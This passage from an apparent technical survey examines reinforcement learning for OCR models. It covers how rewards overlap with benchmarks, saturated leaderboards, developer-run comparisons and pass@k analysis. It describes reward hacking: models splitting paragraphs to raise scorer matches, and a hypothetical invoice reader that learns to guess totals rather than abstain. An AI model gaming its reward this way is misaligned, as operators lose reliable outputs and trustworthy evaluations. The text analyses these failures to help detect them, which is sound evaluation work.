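| LightOnOCR-2-1B | 88.1 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| dots.mocr | 87.4 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| olmOCR 2 | 83.1 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.84 |

Most of olmOCR 2's deficit comes from charts, at 0.14, and text formatting, at 0.02. Its unit tests cover neither, so training did not reward the model for getting them right.

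But olmOCR 2 was built to produce clean plain text in natural reading order, not to transcribe charts or styling, and its SFT data includes only basic descriptions of images. On tables and text content alone, the gap between olmOCR 2 and OCRia-1 shrinks from 0.44 to about 0.12. LightOnOCR-2 was also trained with a version of these unit tests, yet it scores 0.64 on formatting, so training with the tests does not by itself stop a model from marking bold text.

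The table results also count against the idea that olmOCR 2 merely learned its own test. If it had, it should do better against its rivals on olmOCR-bench's tables than on ParseBench's, but it comes last of the nine systems on both. The comparison shows only that a benchmark score doesn't carry over to content the benchmark doesn't test, not that the reward distorted the model. Testing the SFT version of olmOCR 2 on ParseBench would show what reinforcement learning changed.

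### When reward and benchmark share a formula

OCRia-1's lead on ParseBench needs the same scrutiny. Its reward includes ParseBench's own table score, a chart term modelled on the benchmark's chart rule, a chart penalty that runs the same rule, and a term modelled on the formatting tests. Rangapur and colleagues disclose these overlaps. LlamaIndex produced both the model and the benchmark, and three people (Sebastián Acosta, Pierre-Loïc Doulcet and Simon Suo) co-wrote both papers.

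Even so, the reward probably explains only a small part of the lead. In an experiment on image resolution, the same team trained the same base model by SFT alone on about 30,000 pages, less than a third of the full set. That model already averaged 0.83 on ParseBench, with 0.79 on charts and 0.80 on formatting, while the best rival averaged 0.75. Reinforcement learning, the remaining SFT data and checkpoint averaging together added about 0.04. Most of the lead seems to come from training pages chosen for their tables, charts and formatting, which ParseBench also measures.

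The other two benchmarks in the comparison give more independent evidence. PulseBench-Tab scores cropped tables with a formula that OCRia-1's reward does not use. OCRia-1 leads there by 0.84 to 0.82, close to its lead of 0.92 to 0.89 on ParseBench's tables. PulseBench-Tab leaves out tables for which a system gives no usable output, and counting those as zero would widen the lead to about 0.83 against 0.79. The improvement on tables therefore seems real.

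OCRia-1's advantage on charts is less certain. It leads by 19 points on ParseBench's charts but by only 5.7 on the graphics category of fr-bench-pdf2md, a set of difficult French pages. The smaller lead suggests that a buyer shouldn't expect a 19-point advantage on other charts, but it doesn't prove that the larger lead is inflated, because the two categories contain different material.

Testing on new pages with the formula used in training can show that the model has learned something general about that formula, but not that the formula measures what users need, because the test misses any error the reward doesn't count. A better check is to use the output for something, such as compiling it, which is the basis of TexOCR's compilation rate. Wang and colleagues raised the average score by five points with a reward built from the benchmark's own metrics, but the share of papers that compiled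 rose by less than one point.

Results on several benchmarks can also amount to one piece of evidence if the benchmarks share pages or a scoring program. P2TPO won all 13 of its comparisons, but 12 use OmniDocBench's scoring program, and seven use its pages, in their original form or photographed and scanned again. Only FinixDocBench has its own scorer. Training labels can also be chosen with the same metrics that a benchmark uses. In *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report*, eight existing models transcribed each region of a page, and a program chose labels by how well the models agreed. It measured agreement with edit similarity, TEDS and CDM, the three scores that make up OmniDocBench's overall result.

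### Benchmarks near their ceiling

The leading scores on OmniDocBench are now so high that small differences mean little. On version 1.6, *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* gives 96.58 for its model in July 2026, and the Xiaomi developers report 96.83 in September. That difference of 0.25 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.34 that Zu and colleagues found on this benchmark when they repeated GRPO on one model with five random seeds. The overall score also leaves out reading order, which OmniDocBench measures separately, so two models with the same overall score can differ in how often they put a page's text in the wrong order.

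*MinerU2.5-Pro* describes two faults in version 1.5 of the benchmark. That version had almost no hard pages, so the top models' scores were close together. It also matched each piece of output to exactly one piece of the reference. If a model wrote a multi-line formula correctly but split it into blocks differently from the annotator, its score could drop from full marks to nearly zero. Version 1.6 adds a set of hard pages and tries different ways of merging or splitting the output before comparing it with the reference.

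The new matching did not make the rankings stable. Afolabi and Lee took the outputs of their 16 models on the version 1.5 pages and scored the text under six combinations of matching method and reference format. GLM-OCR came second under one combination and thirteenth under another, while RolmOCR moved from fourteenth to fifth. Switching between two formats of the same reference reversed the order of about 31 of the 120 pairs of models under the new matching, but only 12 when the program compared each page as one long string.

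A correct paragraph can score close to zero if the scoring program pairs it with the wrong part of the reference. This affects reinforcement learning as well as rankings, because a model can raise its score by learning to break paragraphs where the reference does, even if it reads no more characters correctly. Scoring the model before and after training with each page as a single string is an easy way to detect this. Afolabi and Lee do not claim that either format gives the right ranking, and it is still unknown which agrees better with human judgement.

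A saturated benchmark can also hide real progress. In Zu and colleagues' experiments, GRPO barely changed the OmniDocBench score but clearly raised the FinixDocBench score. *FinixDoc* (2026) introduced FinixDocBench, a benchmark for financial documents, because models had begun to saturate the general ones.

### Comparisons run by one of the entrants

When a model wins a comparison, its own developers usually ran it. They choose the benchmarks, categories, image resolution and how to clean up each output, and a different set of reasonable choices can change which model wins.

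OCRia-1's main results table puts it first on olmOCR-bench, with 90.5 against 90.2 for Infinity-Parser2-Pro. Those scores cover three of the eight categories, chosen because they test tables and formulas. Over all eight, OCRia-1 scores 84.6 and comes fourth, behind the published scores of Infinity-Parser2-Pro (87.6), LightOnOCR-3 (86.3) and Chandra-OCR-2 (85.8). Rangapur and colleagues also ran most of the rivals themselves and, in a further table, report scores for them 1.8 to 5.7 points below the published ones. OCRia-1 comes first in that table, with 83.5 against 83.2. The report does not explain why OCRia-1's score differs between the two tables, although both runs appear to use the same image size.

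A lead of 0.3 points is too small to show which model is better. Poznanski and colleagues give a margin of error of about 1.1 points for olmOCR 2 on this benchmark, and Rangapur and colleagues estimate that image rendering alone can account for a difference of two or three points between systems. The scorer adds uncertainty too. OCRia-1 failed 440 tests on mathematics papers, but in 143 of them its formula rendered identically to the reference. Counting those as passes would raise its score in that category from 85.0 to 89.9. Other models might also gain, but the report makes the correction only for OCRia-1.

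These choices don't imply bad faith, since the team published the less flattering table and ran LightOnOCR-3 in its best mode, which raised its ParseBench score from 0.61 to 0.75. But the example shows why buyers should test their final candidates on their own documents. A developer who wants to know whether reinforcement learning helped will learn more from comparing one model before and after training than from any ranking, provided that the pages, resolution and clean-up stay the same.

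### New ability or more reliable ability

Suppose a model reads a smudged invoice number correctly in one attempt out of four before training and nine out of ten after. It may have learned to read smudged digits, or it may now more consistently give a reading it already gave some of the time. Researchers distinguish between these explanations by sampling the earlier model many times. If the best of 16 samples from before training is as good as a single sample from after it, the model already had the ability and training made it reliable.

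The share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts is called pass@k. Researchers usually draw more than k samples and average over every way of choosing k of them. If c of n samples are right,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two correct samples out of eight, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. For boxes, a sample can count as right above an IoU of 0.5, and for transcriptions above a chosen edit similarity.

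Scoring a model on the best of several samples can overstate its ability to locate objects, because one sample may be right by luck. If a photograph shows five mugs and the model draws a neat box around one at random each time, at least one of 16 samples will box the right mug 97 per cent of the time, even though the model has understood nothing about the phrase that specifies the mug. A model is much less likely to produce a whole page of correct text by luck.

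Nearly all published results come from text. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models on mathematics before and after training. The trained models did better when each model had only a few attempts, but the original models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces such losses to problems that the original model rarely solves. Correct answers to these problems rarely appear in a group of rollouts, so GRPO usually has no correct answer to reinforce, and training on other problems can make correct answers even rarer. The paper argues that vision-language models run the same risk, but its experiments used mathematics and did not test this.

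Some of the evidence is weak. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised a language model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. On a set of thirty problems, that drop would be one problem. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) warns that an apparent reversal can come from sampling noise or from a length limit that cuts off one model's answers more often than the other's. It recommends comparing the two models problem by problem.

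*AuXSpec* (2026) reports the opposite result for a model trained to write formal specifications of what a program should do. The trained model solved 96.3 per cent of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 85.7 per cent for the SFT model it started from. It also solved more in eight attempts than the SFT model did in 256. It solved 33 problems that the SFT model did not, and missed only one that the SFT model solved, so in this case training seems to have enabled the model to solve new problems.

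There seems to be no published test of this kind for grounding or OCR. Ye and colleagues' experiments come closest. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model with GRPO on visual scenes, and its accuracy at finding the target rose from 0.425 to 0.875 on scenes more crowded than any in training. Accuracy fell to zero when they replaced the test images with plain grey ones. A model trained on grey images improved very little, even when tested on the original images, so the improvement depended on training with the actual scenes.

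But the comparison uses only one attempt per scene before training and one after. If the original model had a 42.5 per cent chance of success on every scene, at least one of four attempts would succeed 89 per cent of the time. The real figure would be lower because some scenes are harder than others, and measuring it would take only a few more samples per scene. Rangapur and colleagues could run a similar test on documents, because they know which pages their model transcribed uniformly badly before reinforcement learning. They would still need to check whether OCRia-1 now gets any of those pages right, and any similar pages that it did not train on.

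For someone who runs a model once per invoice, better reliability is a real improvement. The distinction matters more to developers deciding what to do next. If the model never reads a faint digit correctly, more training on the same reward is unlikely to help, but sharper images might. Giving OCRia-1 about twice as many image tokens per page raised its olmOCR-bench score by 2.4 points with no further training.

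### An acceptance check for an invoice reader

To see how the checks fit together, suppose a company pays 10,000 invoices a month. A model reads the total from each invoice, and the company pays that amount automatically. If the model answers "unreadable", a clerk looks at the invoice instead. The developers have trained the model further with edit similarity as the reward and want to know whether to release the new version.

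They collect 2,000 invoices from suppliers that do not appear in the training data, and take the true totals from the suppliers' own records. They also collect 300 blank pages and delivery notes with no total. They set the thresholds before looking at any results:

| Measure | Threshold | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit similarity of the total (the reward) | none | 0.949 | 0.991 | for information |
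| Total exactly right | at least 96% | 94.0% | 96.5% | pass |
| Wrong total given | at most 1.0% | 1.0% | 3.0% | fail, blocks release |
| Total invented where there is none | 0 of 300 | 0 | 0 | pass |
| Outputs that reach the length limit | at most 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.05% | pass |
| Real improvements among outputs whose reward rose | at least 90% | | 56% | fail |
| Edit similarity on contracts, an earlier task | falls by at most 0.005 | 0.968 | 0.966 | pass |

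The new version should not be deployed, even though its reward and share of exact matches both rose, because it gets three times as many totals wrong. Of 2,000 totals, the old version read 1,880 correctly, got 20 wrong and sent 100 to a clerk. The new version reads 1,930 correctly, gets 60 wrong and sends 10 to a clerk. It has learned to guess because training gives a reward of 0.875 for a total with one wrong digit and nothing for "unreadable".

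Reading the outputs shows the same thing. The reward rose on 90 invoices, all of which the old version had marked as unreadable. The new version gets 50 of them right and 40 wrong.

A wrong total blocks release regardless of the other results, because the company pays it before anyone checks it. An invented total on a blank page also blocks release. If the model failed on length or on the contracts, the developers would investigate but might still release it for invoices alone. Over a month, the new version would save the clerks 450 checks and cause 200 more wrong payments. This is worthwhile only if a wrong payment costs less than 2.25 checks, and recovering an overpayment from a supplier will usually cost far more.

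The developers can now change the reward so that it penalizes a wrong total more than an abstention, and train again. They will also need new test invoices. They chose the new reward after seeing how the model failed on these 2,000, so a good result on the same set would be weaker evidence of improvement than a good result on new invoices.
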